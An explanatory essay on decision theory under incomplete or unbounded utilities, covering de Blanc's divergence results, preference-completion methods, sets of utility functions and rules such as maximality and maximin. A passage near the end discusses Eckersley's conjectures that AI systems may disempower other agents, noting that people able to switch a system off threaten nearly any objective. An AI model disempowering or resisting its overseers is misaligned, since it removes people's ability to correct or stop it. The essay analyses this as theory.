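- These probabilities don't shrink too quickly. If one numbers all possible programs, some computable function of a program's number gives a positive lower bound on its probability.
- The utility of outputs has no limit in size, and some computable function that also has no limit never exceeds that size.

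Under these conditions, the expected utility of any untried input is undefined. The proof builds a series of hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink:

1. Choose an untried input and run the numbered programs on it. Let B(j) be the largest output from any of the programs up to number j, leaving out programs that never stop.
2. No computable function can stay above B. If one did, somebody could write a program that looked up its own number and then produced an output larger than B allows at that number. B therefore overtakes every computable function infinitely often.
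3. For each program that stops, construct an environment that matches all the observations so far and then responds to the untried input with an outcome whose utility is at least as large in size as that program's output.
4. By the second condition, the probabilities of these environments have a computable lower bound. The reciprocal of that bound is also computable, so B overtakes it infinitely often. Each time, the probability multiplied by the size of the utility is at least 1.
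5. A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more can't settle on a finite total.

De Blanc concludes that, under these assumptions, a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. Hanson's proposal makes probabilities fall as fast as the stakes rise, which violates the second condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) covers an agent that acts repeatedly and cares only about the whole sequence of its perceptions. If its utilities have no upper limit, in a sense that a program can verify, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. With no lower limit, it is minus infinity or undefined, and with neither limit, it is undefined. De Blanc admits that it is questionable to assume an agent cares only about perceptions, which is like caring about how your family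 looks to you instead of about your family. The decision-maker cares about other people's eyes, so the theorem doesn't apply to her directly, though de Blanc thinks the argument might extend to other kinds of utility function.

If it does, valuing X by adding harms without limit makes the original problem much worse. At the start, only acts that differed in their chance of X were hard to compare. Now every act, including A, may lack a finite expected utility, because her hypotheses include harm to ever larger crowds, with probabilities that don't fall fast enough to offset the added harm.

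De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this. She could consider fewer hypotheses, or use a utility function that no program can calculate, such as the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. This utility is unbounded and has a finite expectation, but it doesn't measure anything people value. The simplest solution, as he says, is a bounded utility function.

Even a bounded utility function doesn't guarantee a best choice. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that should take a certain action eventually but always does better to wait one more step. If acting at step n is worth 1 − 1/n and never acting is worth 0, all the values are between 0 and 1 and no policy is best. The paper rules this out by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that two histories have similar values if they are the same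 for long enough. The utility function in the example isn't continuous, because waiting forever is the same as acting at step one million until that step arrives, but the first is worth 0 and the second almost 1.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that these difficulties don't come from any one formula. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting any extra life is about one in five sextillion.

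She has three options. If she is reckless, she accepts every exchange and gives up a guaranteed year of life for a tiny chance of an immensely long life. If she is timid, at some point she refuses a very slightly smaller probability of winning, no matter how many times larger the reward would be. Or she can approve of every exchange and still prefer the first ticket to the last, in which case her preferences are not transitive.

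A person who adds harms without limit is reckless, which is why she pays the mugger. Putting a ceiling on the total makes her timid instead. If the ceiling is 25,000, a 0.5 chance of a trillion specks has an expected utility of about −12,497, and a 0.499 chance of 3^^^3 specks has one of −12,475. She would therefore risk 3^^^3 specks instead of a trillion to lower the probability by 0.001. Ignoring small probabilities is also timid, but with a sudden jump instead of a gradual levelling off.

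All three options are unattractive, so an extension shouldn't be rejected just because it gives a strange verdict in some case. If the decision-maker wants to keep expected utility and a wide range of hypotheses, a ceiling seems the least damaging choice, because she can still compare her acts. But this doesn't tell her whether the ceiling should be above or below 29,900, or whether to choose A or B.

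### Build an extension from the judgments you have

She might not need a principle about harm if a mechanical procedure could turn whatever comparisons she can make into a complete utility function. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed such a procedure while trying to construct a utility function from a person's scattered preferences. It starts from what he calls partial preferences, which compare only some possible worlds.

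In the simplest case, the comparisons form separate chains, each ordered from worst to best. If a chain has n + 1 members, numbered from 0 at the bottom to n at the top, member k gets the utility

U(k) = 2k − n

Neighbours in a chain are always 2 apart, and every chain is centred on zero. An outcome that appears in no comparison is a chain of one, so it gets 0. When the comparisons branch, the procedure makes the gaps between neighbours as equal as possible by minimising the sum of their squares while keeping the average gap at 2.

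With three outcomes, good, bad and X, the answer depends on what the decision-maker is willing to say:

| What she says | Good | Bad | X | u(X) if bad is 0 and good is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good is better than bad | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50 |
| Good is better than bad, and good is better than X | 4/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Good is better than bad, and bad is better than X | 2 | 0 | −2 | −100 |

If she says nothing about X, the procedure places it halfway between good and bad, which nobody would accept for 3^^^3 specks. If she ranks it last, the procedure puts X as far below bad as bad is below good. That distance comes from the rule of equal spacing, not from her beliefs. If she also ranked 299 crowds of different sizes between X and bad, each would add another step of 100. X would drop to −30,000, and she would have to switch from B to A only because her list was longer.

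The procedure can also contradict what she already knows. Given only the order of good, middling and bad, it puts middling at 50, although she values it at 60. A reader noticed a related problem when someone has separate chains of preferences, such as one about worlds where everyone's needs are met and another about worlds of extreme poverty. The procedure centres both chains on zero, so the average world in the first comes out no better than the average world in the second. Armstrong offered the procedure as an early piece of a larger model and later marked it obsolete.

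*Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, describes a method that changes the person's preferences as little as possible. The method draws a dot for each outcome and an arrow from each outcome to any that the person considers worse. In a complete and consistent ranking, exactly one arrow joins every pair of outcomes and the arrows never form a loop. The method counts how many arrows it would have to add or delete to reach each such ranking, and keeps the one that needs the fewest changes.

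In niplav's small example there are three outcomes and a single arrow, from a to b. If a is good, b is bad and the third outcome is X, the candidates are:

| Ranking from best to worst | Changes needed |
|---|---|
| Good, bad, X | Add 2 arrows |
| Good, X, bad | Add 2 arrows |
| X, good, bad | Add 2 arrows |
| Any ranking with bad above good | Delete 1 arrow and add 3 |

Three rankings tie, with X first in one, second in another and last in the third. If she also says that bad is better than X, the ranking good, bad, X needs only one more arrow and wins outright, but only because she has already said where X belongs.

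Such ties are common. niplav's *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* (2024) applies the method to every possible set of arrows on three outcomes and finds an average of 2.6 equally close rankings. Only 28 percent of the sets have a single closest ranking. With five outcomes, the average is 9.4, and only about 10 percent have a single closest ranking. If a person has no preferences among n outcomes, all n! rankings tie. Finding a closest ranking is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast for large numbers of outcomes.

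The same work discusses HodgeRank, a faster procedure that treats each arrow as a claim that one outcome is a unit better than another and finds the numbers that best fit these claims. With the single arrow from good to bad, it puts X halfway between them. niplav also suggests treating tied rankings as votes. If each of the three rankings above gives 2 points to its first choice and 1 to its second, good gets 5 points, X gets 3 and bad gets 1. X is again halfway between good and bad, as in Armstrong's procedure, because each method is symmetrical and she has given no information that would break the symmetry.

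The minimal-edit method is more useful for preferences that contradict each other. If she ranked good above bad, bad above X and X above good, reversing any one of the three judgments would remove the cycle. But when her judgments have gaps but no contradictions, the method has nothing to delete and returns every complete ranking that Szpilrajn's theorem allows. These rankings also lack the distances between outcomes that expected utility needs. Preferences among lotteries would supply those distances, but niplav looked for a way to repair such preferences and found no satisfactory method that covers them all.

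## Keep a range of values and choose a rule for deciding

The procedures for completing the decision-maker's preferences produced several utility functions, and she has no good reason to pick one. She could instead keep every completed utility function she isn't willing to rule out and check whether any act is best under all of them. If none is, she needs a further rule, and the available rules don't all give the same answer.

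### From a missing number to a set of utility functions

Suppose she still can't say how bad X is but is sure of two comparisons. X is worse than the bad outcome, so u(X) is below 0. She would also rather take one chance in 10,001 of X, with the good outcome otherwise, than have the bad outcome for certain. This gamble beats the bad outcome only if

u(X) + 10,000 · 100 > 0

so u(X) is above −1,000,000. Any number between −1,000,000 and 0 fits everything she has said, and each one gives a complete utility function that keeps good at 100, middling at 60 and bad at 0. Together these functions form her set of utility functions.

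The single utility function in Aumann's theorem also ranks pairs about which she has no view. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a set of functions can match her preferences exactly. If her preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any two lotteries p and q,

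p is at least as good as q if and only if Σ p(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ q(o) · u(o) for every u in U

where the sums run over the outcomes o. When some functions in U favour p and others favour q, she has no preference between them, and she isn't indifferent either. The theorem covers any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones. The set is also unique in a well-defined sense. Two sets that represent the same preferences can differ only in ways that never affect a unanimous verdict, as when one of them also contains an average of two functions that both share.

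There is a geometrical reason why this works, which Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, uses for a closely related theorem.

1. Write each lottery as a list of probabilities and subtract one list from another. B minus A* is +0.899 for good, −0.999 for middling, +0.1 for bad and 0 for X.
2. By the independence axiom, her preference between two lotteries depends only on this difference.
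3. Collect all the differences that she regards as improvements. If two differences are improvements, any sum of them with positive weights is also one, so the collection has the shape of a cone.
4. Each utility function that fits her preferences divides the space of differences in two, with the whole cone on the favourable side.
5. Given continuity, any difference outside the cone lies on the unfavourable side of at least one such function. A difference that is favourable for all of them must therefore belong to the cone.

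*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) builds a similar cone from comparisons between alternatives, without asking anyone to judge lotteries. Making only these comparisons would be easier for the decision-maker, but it would give her much less information about her utilities. If she said only that good is better than middling, middling is better than bad, and bad is better than X, any spacing between the four outcomes would fit, and she couldn't even reproduce her value of 60 for middling.

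### When the probabilities are uncertain too

A person may be unsure of both her probabilities and her utilities. She could keep a set of each and allow any combination, or keep a set of pairs, each made up of a probability distribution and the utility function that goes with it.

The choice can affect her decision. Suppose two experts advise her about B. One puts the chance of X at 0.001 and its utility at −10,000, and the other puts the chance at 0.0001 and the utility at −100,000. Either way, X contributes −10 to B's total. If B's other outcomes contribute about 90, both experts value B at about 80, which is more than A. But if she separates the probabilities from the utilities, she also has to consider a 0.001 chance of something worth −100,000, a combination neither expert holds. On that combination B is worth about −10, so B no longer passes the unanimity rule.

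Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane worked out axioms for sets of probability-utility pairs. Nau explains that such sets are awkward to handle because the average of two pairs is usually not a pair. For example, one pair might give rain a probability of 0.2 and some outcome a utility of 0.2, while another gives both 0.8. In their average, rain has a probability of 0.5. The outcome contributes (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34 to expected utility in rain and (0.16 + 0.16)/2 = 0.16 in dry weather. Dividing by the probabilities gives the outcome a utility of 0.68 in rain and 0.32 in dry weather, whereas a pair would give it the same utility in both.

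Nau shows that without completeness, the usual axioms for this setting give a convex representing set, one that contains all such averages. Its members may have utilities that vary with the state, and only one has to be a genuine pair. To represent preferences by pairs alone, Nau has to strengthen the axiom that keeps an outcome's value the same in every state. The decision-maker can avoid this complication because she knows the probabilities of her five acts.

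### What unanimity settles

With u(X) anywhere from −1,000,000 to 0, her acts have these expected utilities:

| Act | Expected utility | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 89.9 + 0.001 · u(X) | −910.1 | 89.9 |
| C | 1 + 0.99 · u(X) | −989,999 | 1 |
| D | 50 + 0.5 · u(X) | −499,950 | 50 |
| A* | 59.94 + 0.001 · u(X) | −940.06 | 59.94 |

A still beats C, D and A*, but it is better than B on some functions and worse on others, so the unanimity rule can't rank A against B.

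The ranges for B and A* overlap almost completely, although cancellation has shown that B is better. She therefore has to compare the two acts under one utility function at a time. If she compared B's worst case with A*'s best case, she would be valuing X at −1,000,000 in one act and 0 in the other.

A narrower range can settle the choice between A and B. If the torture, at −20,000, marks the bottom of the range, B lies between 69.9 and 89.9 and wins unanimously. (Two puzzles about options that a person can't rank, opaque sweetening and negative dominance, raise doubts about unanimity even where it gives a verdict.)

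Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study groups whose members each have a set of utility functions. The usual Pareto principle requires the group to accept any ranking that every member accepts, but it lets the group drop utility functions that every member takes seriously. Kurata and Nakamura add a second principle that if no member thinks one lottery is at least as good as another, the group shouldn't think so either. When all the members have the same set, the two principles together require the group to have that set too. If every member's range for u(X) runs down to −1,000,000, the committee can't cut it off at −20,000 just to reach a decision in favor of B.

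### Rules for when the functions disagree

Several rules go beyond unanimity. With the wide range, they give these answers for A and B:

| Rule | Comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Neither act is better on every function | Either |
| E-admissibility | Each act is best on some function | Either |
| Maximin | Worst cases of 60 and −910.1 | A |
| Minimax regret | Maximum regrets of 29.9 and 970.1 | A |
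| Hurwicz weighting | Weighted average of best and worst cases | B only if the best case gets a weight above 0.97 |
| Cautious expected utility | Least favourable certain equivalent of each act | A |

Under maximality, an act is permissible unless some other available act is better on every function in the set. Under E-admissibility, an act is permissible only if it is best, or tied for best, on at least one function. The two rules agree when there are only two acts, apart from some cases involving ties, but they can differ when there are three. Let F be an act with a 0.7 chance of good, a 0.2995 chance of bad and a 0.0005 chance of X, so that it is worth 70 + 0.0005 · u(X):

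| u(X) | A | B | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 89.9 | 70 |
| −10,000 | 60 | 79.9 | 65 |
| −29,900 | 60 | 60 | 55.05 |
| −50,000 | 60 | 39.9 | 45 |
| −1,000,000 | 60 | −910.1 | −430 |

F beats A when X is mild and beats B when X is terrible, so maximality allows it. But F is never the best of the three, so E-admissibility excludes it. That seems right if she thinks one of the functions expresses her real values but doesn't know which, because F would be a mistake whichever one it is. If she thinks X has no exact value, she may see F as a reasonable compromise. Even then, she could do better by tossing a fair coin between A and B. The toss is worth 74.95 + 0.0005 · u(X), which beats F by 4.95 on every function, so maximality also excludes F once she can toss a coin.

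The advantage of both rules is that they add nothing to her values. A function is in the set only because she couldn't rule it out. If two such functions disagree about A and B, her values so far don't favour either act, and a rule that picked one would need a reason from outside her values. The drawback is that both rules then permit either act, so they don't help her choose.

### The complaint that maximality ignores evidence

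Critics of maximality object that it is insensitive to almost everything a person learns. Suppose the decision-maker thinks harder about the specks and raises the bottom of her range from −1,000,000 to −30,000, which eliminates 97 percent of the range. B's lead over A now runs from −0.1 to 29.9, so maximality still allows both acts. If she raises the bottom by another 200, to −29,800, B's lead is always positive and A becomes impermissible. A change of 200 points alters the verdict after a change of 970,000 did not, although she could hardly explain why her range should stop at −29,800 and not at −30,000.

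The critics also give a more dramatic example, in which an act would add a nanosecond of torture on the least favourable estimate and save a whole group from being tortured for life on the most favourable one. Maximality lets her do nothing, because acting is very slightly worse on one estimate in her set.

One suggested remedy is to let betterness come in degrees. If one act's lead over another runs from a negative number a to a positive number b, it gets a score of

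(a + b) / (b − a)

which is close to 1 when nearly all the range is favourable and close to −1 when nearly all of it is unfavourable. B's score against A is −0.94 with the original range and 0.99 when the bottom is −30,000. It reaches 1 when the lead is never negative. Her thinking now affects the verdict at every stage.

The score assumes that the length of a range measures the strength of a reason, which a defender of maximality will deny. The decision-maker got −1,000,000 from a gamble that used a round number for convenience. If a function is in the set only because the decision-maker can't rule it out, the values below −29,900 don't count for more just because there are more of them.

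Rules that compare midpoints can also change their verdict when both acts acquire the same additional consequences. In this example, four utility functions give the following expected utilities:

| Function | First act | Second act | Shared addition | First act with addition | Second act with addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
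| 4 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Midpoint of range | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first act has the higher midpoint before the addition and the lower one afterwards, although the addition is the same for both. This can happen only when there are several gaps, because then the function that is worst for one act may be best for another. When X is the only gap, a lower u(X) never raises the value of any act. Supporters of degrees reply that adding the same thing to both acts changes the range of each total, and a comparison of totals may reflect this. But the decision-maker could ignore most of the world when comparing her acts only because what they shared cancelled out, and that seems a lot to give up for a smoother verdict.

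### Maximin and minimax regret

Under maximin, she scores each act by its lowest expected utility and chooses the act with the highest score. The lowest expected utility is 60 for A and −910.1 for B, so she chooses A. This rule is attractive if she has to answer to other people for the result, because she can tell anyone who holds a view she takes seriously that A's expected utility is at least 60 on that view.

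The problem with maximin is that it uses only the bottom of the range, the part she is least sure of. Suppose a gamble has one chance in ten thousand of X and otherwise gives the good outcome. At the bottom of her range it is worth 99.99 − 100 = −0.01, so under maximin she must take the bad outcome for certain, even though the gamble is worth more than 0 on all but the lowest 0.01 percent of her range.

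Minimax regret takes account of both possible mistakes, choosing A when B is better and choosing B when A is better. The regret of an act on a given utility function is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best available act. If she chooses A and X is no worse than bad, her regret is 89.9 − 60 = 29.9. If she chooses B and X is worth −1,000,000, her regret is 60 + 910.1 = 970.1. The rule is to choose the act whose largest regret is smallest, so she chooses A.

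This rule is less cautious than maximin. If the bottom of the range were −50,000, B's largest regret would be only 20.1 and she would choose B, whereas she would still choose A under maximin. Under minimax regret, she chooses B if the bottom of the range is above −59,800, which is twice as far down as the break-even value.

The drawback is that an act she doesn't choose can affect her choice between the others. Suppose the range goes down to −62,000. A's largest regret is 29.9 and B's is 32.1, so she chooses A. Now someone offers her a third act, with a 0.99 chance of good and a 0.01 chance of X. This act may be worth as much as 99, which raises A's largest regret to 39. B's largest regret is still 32.1, and the new act's is 581, so she switches from A to B because of an offer she turns down. A defender can say that regret depends on what one could have had, so a new opportunity should make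 a difference. This is plausible as a description of how people feel, but she learns nothing from the new act about whether A is better than B.

### Hurwicz weighting

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between looking only at the worst case and looking only at the best. She picks a weight α between 0 and 1 for the best case and gives the worst case the rest. B's score is

α · 89.9 + (1 − α) · (−910.1) = −910.1 + 1,000α

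which is above 60 only if α is above 0.9701. With a weight of 0 the rule is maximin. A person can set α to suit her temperament and use the same weight for every decision, which gives her some consistency that case-by-case guesses would lack.

It is hard to justify any particular weight, though, and in this example choosing one amounts to choosing an extension, which she kept a range to avoid. Every act with a chance of X is at its best when u(X) is 0 and at its worst when u(X) is −1,000,000. Weighting the two cases therefore gives exactly the same scores as setting u(X) to −1,000,000 · (1 − α), a value she hasn't had to defend. A weight of 0.5 is equivalent to valuing X at −500,000, and maximin to valuing it at −1,000,000.

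Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin give more elaborate rules of this type in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*. They construct complete rankings of acts from generalised intervals of expected values, for agents who have imprecise probabilities as well as partial preferences. The more a rule relies on the ends of an interval, the more it matters how the person arrived at them.

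### The scale matters again

Maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz weighting all compare numbers from different utility functions, so they need a common scale. The axioms don't provide one, because they determine each function only up to the choice of zero and unit.

The decision-maker fixed bad at 0 and good at 100 on every function. She could equally have fixed X at 0 and good at 100 and let the value of bad vary. Each function would rank lotteries exactly as before, but the numbers would change:

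| Old value of X | A on the new scale | B on the new scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 89.9 |
| −1,000,000 | 99.996 | 99.899 |

A's worst case is now 60 and B's is 89.9, so maximin favours B. A's largest regret is still 29.9, but B's is about 0.1, so minimax regret favours B too. Unanimity, maximality and E-admissibility give the same answers on both scales because they depend only on how each function ranks the acts.

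She has some reason to prefer the original scale, because she is confident about the values of the outcomes good and bad, and it seems natural to measure the uncertain outcome against them. But this is an extra judgement, and without it none of these three rules selects A.

Cautious expected utility avoids the difficulty by comparing outcomes instead of numbers. Fabio Maccheroni in 2002, and Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues in 2015, studied people who have several utility functions in mind and choose cautiously among risky prospects. The rule that the later work introduced is easiest to follow with money:

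1. For each utility function, find the sum of money for certain that is exactly as good as the lottery.
2. Score the lottery by the smallest of these sums.
3. Choose the lottery with the highest score.

Rescaling a function doesn't change these sums. To use the rule on B, the decision-maker needs to know the values of a series of guaranteed outcomes, from very bad to good. Under the function with u(X) = −1,000,000, B is equal in value to a guaranteed harm worth −910.1, which is far worse than the middling outcome she gets from A. She therefore chooses A, whatever scale she uses.

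The rule suits someone who wants to take a risk only if she is sure that it is worth taking. If even one of her utility functions ranks a certain outcome above a gamble, she chooses the certain outcome. The rule therefore makes her overcautious in the same way as maximin. It also requires a series of certain outcomes that she can value precisely. She has such a series for ordinary harms, but someone who cannot state a value for many outcomes might not.

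Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, note that this kind of caution can lead to convex preferences, which means that someone indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much. Suppose there are two acts and two utility functions on an agreed scale. The first act is worth 0 on one function and 100 on the other, and the second act has the reverse values. Either act may be worth 0, but a coin toss between them is worth 50 on both functions, so a cautious person will prefer the toss to either act. Quah and Tang show how to test from a person's choices whether her preferences could have this form. Oddly, once the coin has landed, she is left with one of the acts she wanted to avoid choosing outright.

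### Calculate the range from its shape

So far the decision-maker has found the ends of her range by considering one gamble at a time. She could also make a general assumption about her utility function and calculate what follows. Armbruster and Delage do this in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*. They consider every utility function that fits a person's known choices between lotteries and has an assumed shape. They may assume, for instance, that the person is risk-averse, or that her function is S-shaped, which usually means that she is cautious about gains and takes risks to avoid losses. They then look for the act with the highest worst-case expected utility across these functions.

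With a finite list of outcomes, the calculation can go as follows:

1. Treat the utility of each outcome as an unknown number, and fix two of them to set the scale.
2. Turn each known preference into an inequality. If she prefers one lottery to another, its expected utility must be at least as high.
3. Add inequalities for the shape, such as the condition that more money is never worse.
4. For each act, find the lowest expected utility that satisfies all the inequalities.
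5. Choose the act for which this lowest value is highest.

An example shows how much she can learn from the shape of a function. Let h(n) be the harm done by n small injuries. She judges that h(1) = 1 and h(10) = 8. She also assumes that h is increasing, so more injuries are worse, and concave, so each extra injury adds no more harm than the one before. Concavity implies that an even chance of 1,000 injuries or none can't be worse than 500 injuries for certain, which she can check against her own views. She wants to find h(1,000).

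It must be at least 8, because 1,000 injuries are worse than 10. Between the first injury and the tenth, the harm rose by 7 in 9 steps, an average of 7/9 per injury. By concavity, no later injury can add more than that, so

h(1,000) ≤ 8 + 990 · 7/9 = 778

The range from 8 to 778 is wide but may be narrow enough for a decision. If the injuries are dust specks and the first has a utility of −0.0001, a thousand specks have a total utility between −0.0008 and −0.0778, far above the break-even value of −29,900.

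For 3^^^3 specks, the same reasoning gives

8 ≤ h(3^^^3) ≤ 8 + (3^^^3 − 10) · 7/9

The break-even value corresponds to a harm of 299 million, which lies between these limits. The upper limit is too high to be useful, and judging other manageable numbers of specks would hardly improve it. Even if she could also judge a million specks and a billion, the last measured increase per speck, multiplied by almost 3^^^3, would still be enormous unless the harm had stopped rising altogether. She would again have to assume a ceiling to get a useful limit.

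Without a lower limit on u(X), maximin gives every act with any chance of X a score of minus infinity, so it ranks B and A* equally even though B is better on every function. Hurwicz weighting fails in the same way for any weight below 1. Minimax regret still ranks B above A*, because the chance of X cancels, but it ranks A above B however small B's chance of X is. Maximality and E-admissibility still reject A* and allow both A and B.

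### Reduce the caution

Planning for the worst case can make decisions too conservative even when the range of values is finite. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* that this may happen when the set of utility functions is large. They choose questions that shrink the set quickly and propose a less pessimistic way to use the functions that remain.

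Zhang and colleagues' method starts from the "analytic centre" of the set, a point well inside all its boundaries, and uses it as a provisional estimate of the person's utilities. It then allows for departures from that estimate, with separate limits and weights in different directions, instead of going straight to the worst function in the set. The person can adjust these weights to make the decision more or less cautious. In tests on a portfolio problem, they report that the method balanced protecting against error with avoiding excessive caution.

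For a single range, the analytic centre is the midpoint. If the decision-maker's range went from −50,000 to 0, the centre would be −25,000. B would be worth 64.9 there, and she could choose it if she allowed only small departures from the centre. Under maximin she would choose A, since B could be worth as little as 39.9. With the original range, the centre is −500,000, where B is worth −410.1, so she would choose A even without extra caution. The method is more convincing for investments than for X, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the person has a true utility function over money and can answer questions that reveal it. A central estimate can therefore be close to the true function, whereas the midpoint of a range for X may only reflect where she happened to set the limits.

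### Incomplete objectives for AI systems

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that artificial systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as those that allocate medical resources or control weapons, should have incomplete preferences by design, because plausible moral principles can contradict each other. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several results of this kind about populations. One involves four principles, including the principle that adding people with good lives while making everyone else better off doesn't make things worse. No complete ranking of populations can satisfy all four, because together they produce a cycle.

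A designer could give up one of the principles, but Eckersley thinks this would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which one to give up. He suggests giving the system a partial ordering instead, so that it can classify one outcome as better than, worse than, equal to or incomparable with another. When a principle requires one outcome to be at least as good as another, the system may then treat the two as incomparable, which neither satisfies nor contradicts the principle.

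Eckersley proves that at least two of the principles in a cycle must end this way. Suppose only the last one did. All the others would hold and, by transitivity, would rank the first outcome in the cycle against the last. Those two outcomes would then be comparable, which contradicts the assumption.

Someone who accepts every step of Yudkowsky's argument about torture and dust specks but still thinks the torture is worse has a cycle. By Eckersley's theorem, she can't remove it by keeping every step and calling the torture and the specks incomparable, because the steps together imply that the specks are worse. She has to doubt at least one of the steps as well. Keeping a set of utility functions would have the same effect. If some have a ceiling for each kind of pain and others don't, they differ on some of the steps between enormous crowds as well as on the final comparison.

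Eckersley also considers a system that gives a probability to each possible ranking. Every complete ranking violates at least one principle in the cycle, so the principles' probabilities of being violated must add up to at least 1. With four principles, at least one must have a probability of a quarter or more of being violated.

He admits that the hardest question for partial orderings is what a system should do when its options are incomparable. It could do nothing, ask a human supervisor, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good or do research to break the tie. He considers none of these ideal. The decision-maker has much the same choices when maximality allows both A and B, except that doing nothing may be unavailable or may itself be one of the acts she can't rank.

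Eckersley ends with two conjectures about powerful systems. The first is that a system with a mathematically certain, open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower other agents, because they might interfere. The second is that a system with uncertain objectives will do so only if those agents are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives. He draws a comparison with totalitarian politics, which has often rested on moral certainty, but he proves neither conjecture. The exception in the second could be large, because people who can switch a system off threaten nearly anything it might be trying to achieve. If disempowering them scores higher on every utility function in the system's set, it is the better choice under the unanimity rule.

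## Test the ranges against principles of consistent choice

If u(X) can be anywhere from −1,000,000 to 0 and the torture has utility −20,000, then 3^^^3 specks are better than fifty years of torture under some of the decision-maker's utility functions and worse under others, so she leaves the two unranked. That may be reasonable, but several principles that look obvious for ordinary gambles conflict for gambles over unranked outcomes.

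### Twenty dollars in one of two boxes

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes having no preference between two items and still having none after somebody slightly improves one of them. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, presents Hare's puzzle about this attitude, called opaque sweetening, with two holidays, one skiing in the Alps and one at a beach. Somebody tosses a fair coin to decide which voucher goes into which of two closed boxes, then adds $20 to the larger box:

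| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | Alps + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Regular | Beach | Alps |

You don't prefer either holiday to the other, and $20 isn't enough to change that. You have to choose a box without looking inside.

One argument is that you must take the larger box. Each box gives you an even chance of each holiday, and the larger one also gives you $20. Hare thinks this is a reason to take the larger box, and that you have no reason to take the regular one, because anything you could say in its favour applies equally to the other. Doody's version of the argument uses a third gamble, the larger box without the money:

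1. The larger box without the money offers the same prizes as the regular box with the same probabilities, so you should be indifferent between them.
2. Adding $20 improves the larger box however the coin landed, so you should prefer it with the money.
3. If you prefer one thing to a second and are indifferent between the second and a third, you should prefer the first to the third. You should therefore prefer the larger box with the money to the regular box.

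The opposing argument is that you may take either box. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between the Alps with $20 and the beach. If it landed tails, the choice is between the beach with $20 and the Alps. You have no preference in either case. You therefore know that you wouldn't prefer the box with the $20 if you could see inside both, and it seems odd that you should have to prefer it just because you don't know how the coin landed.

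Hare later discussed the same dispute in the ethics book *The Limits of Kindness*. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a rescuer who has no preference between saving one person in three hours and saving a different person in two and a half. If she doesn't know who is in which situation, she should choose the quicker rescue according to the first argument. According to the second, which Hare calls Deferentialism, she may adopt the attitude she would have if she knew all the facts, so she may choose either.

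Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield defend the second view by analogy with weak dominance. If one option is sure to be at least as good as another, you are never required to choose the other. They reason in much the same way about an option that is sure not to be worse. Miriam Schoenfield worries that anyone who requires you to take the larger box is "imposing requirements that transcend what we actually care about: the achievement of value."

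### Do only the chances matter?

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, treat the puzzle as a conflict between two principles:

- Stochastic dominance: you must prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to give you something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to.
- Statewise maximality: if you may reasonably lack a preference for the first gamble's outcome over the second's in every state, you may reasonably lack a preference for the first gamble.

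Stochastic dominance requires you to take the larger box, but statewise maximality makes that optional. Stochastic dominance is useful even to someone who knows only the order of her outcomes. For instance, it lets the decision-maker rank B above D and D above C. It doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because B is more likely to give her the good outcome, while A is more likely to give her at least the middling one.

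Francis and Gustafsson defend stochastic dominance and reject statewise maximality. They first question whether you can always defer to your better-informed self. Suppose one ticket adds a dollar to your holiday if a fair coin lands heads, and another adds it if the coin lands tails. You should be indifferent between the tickets now, though you wouldn't be once you knew how the coin had landed. Similarly, if a bet on either side of the coin costs $10 and returns $15 if it wins, you know that one of the two bets is better than not betting, but you should refuse both because each loses $2.50 on average. Deferentialists therefore have to explain why you may copy your better-informed self's lack of preference when you can't copy these other attitudes.

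Schoenfield's worry doesn't depend on deference. It is that a rule for gambles should serve your preferences about what you end up with, and you know that you won't prefer what is in the larger box. Francis and Gustafsson agree that final outcomes are what matter, but they think you should look at the reasons behind your preferences as well as the overall verdicts. In their example, you have no preference between being a lawyer, which pays more, and being a poet, which is more fulfilling:

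| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

Suppose the lawyer earns $100,000 more. On heads the sweetened gamble pays $99,999 less than the plain one, and on tails it pays $100,001 more. The gains and losses in fulfilment cancel out however much fulfilment is worth, and the sweetened gamble pays $1 more on average.

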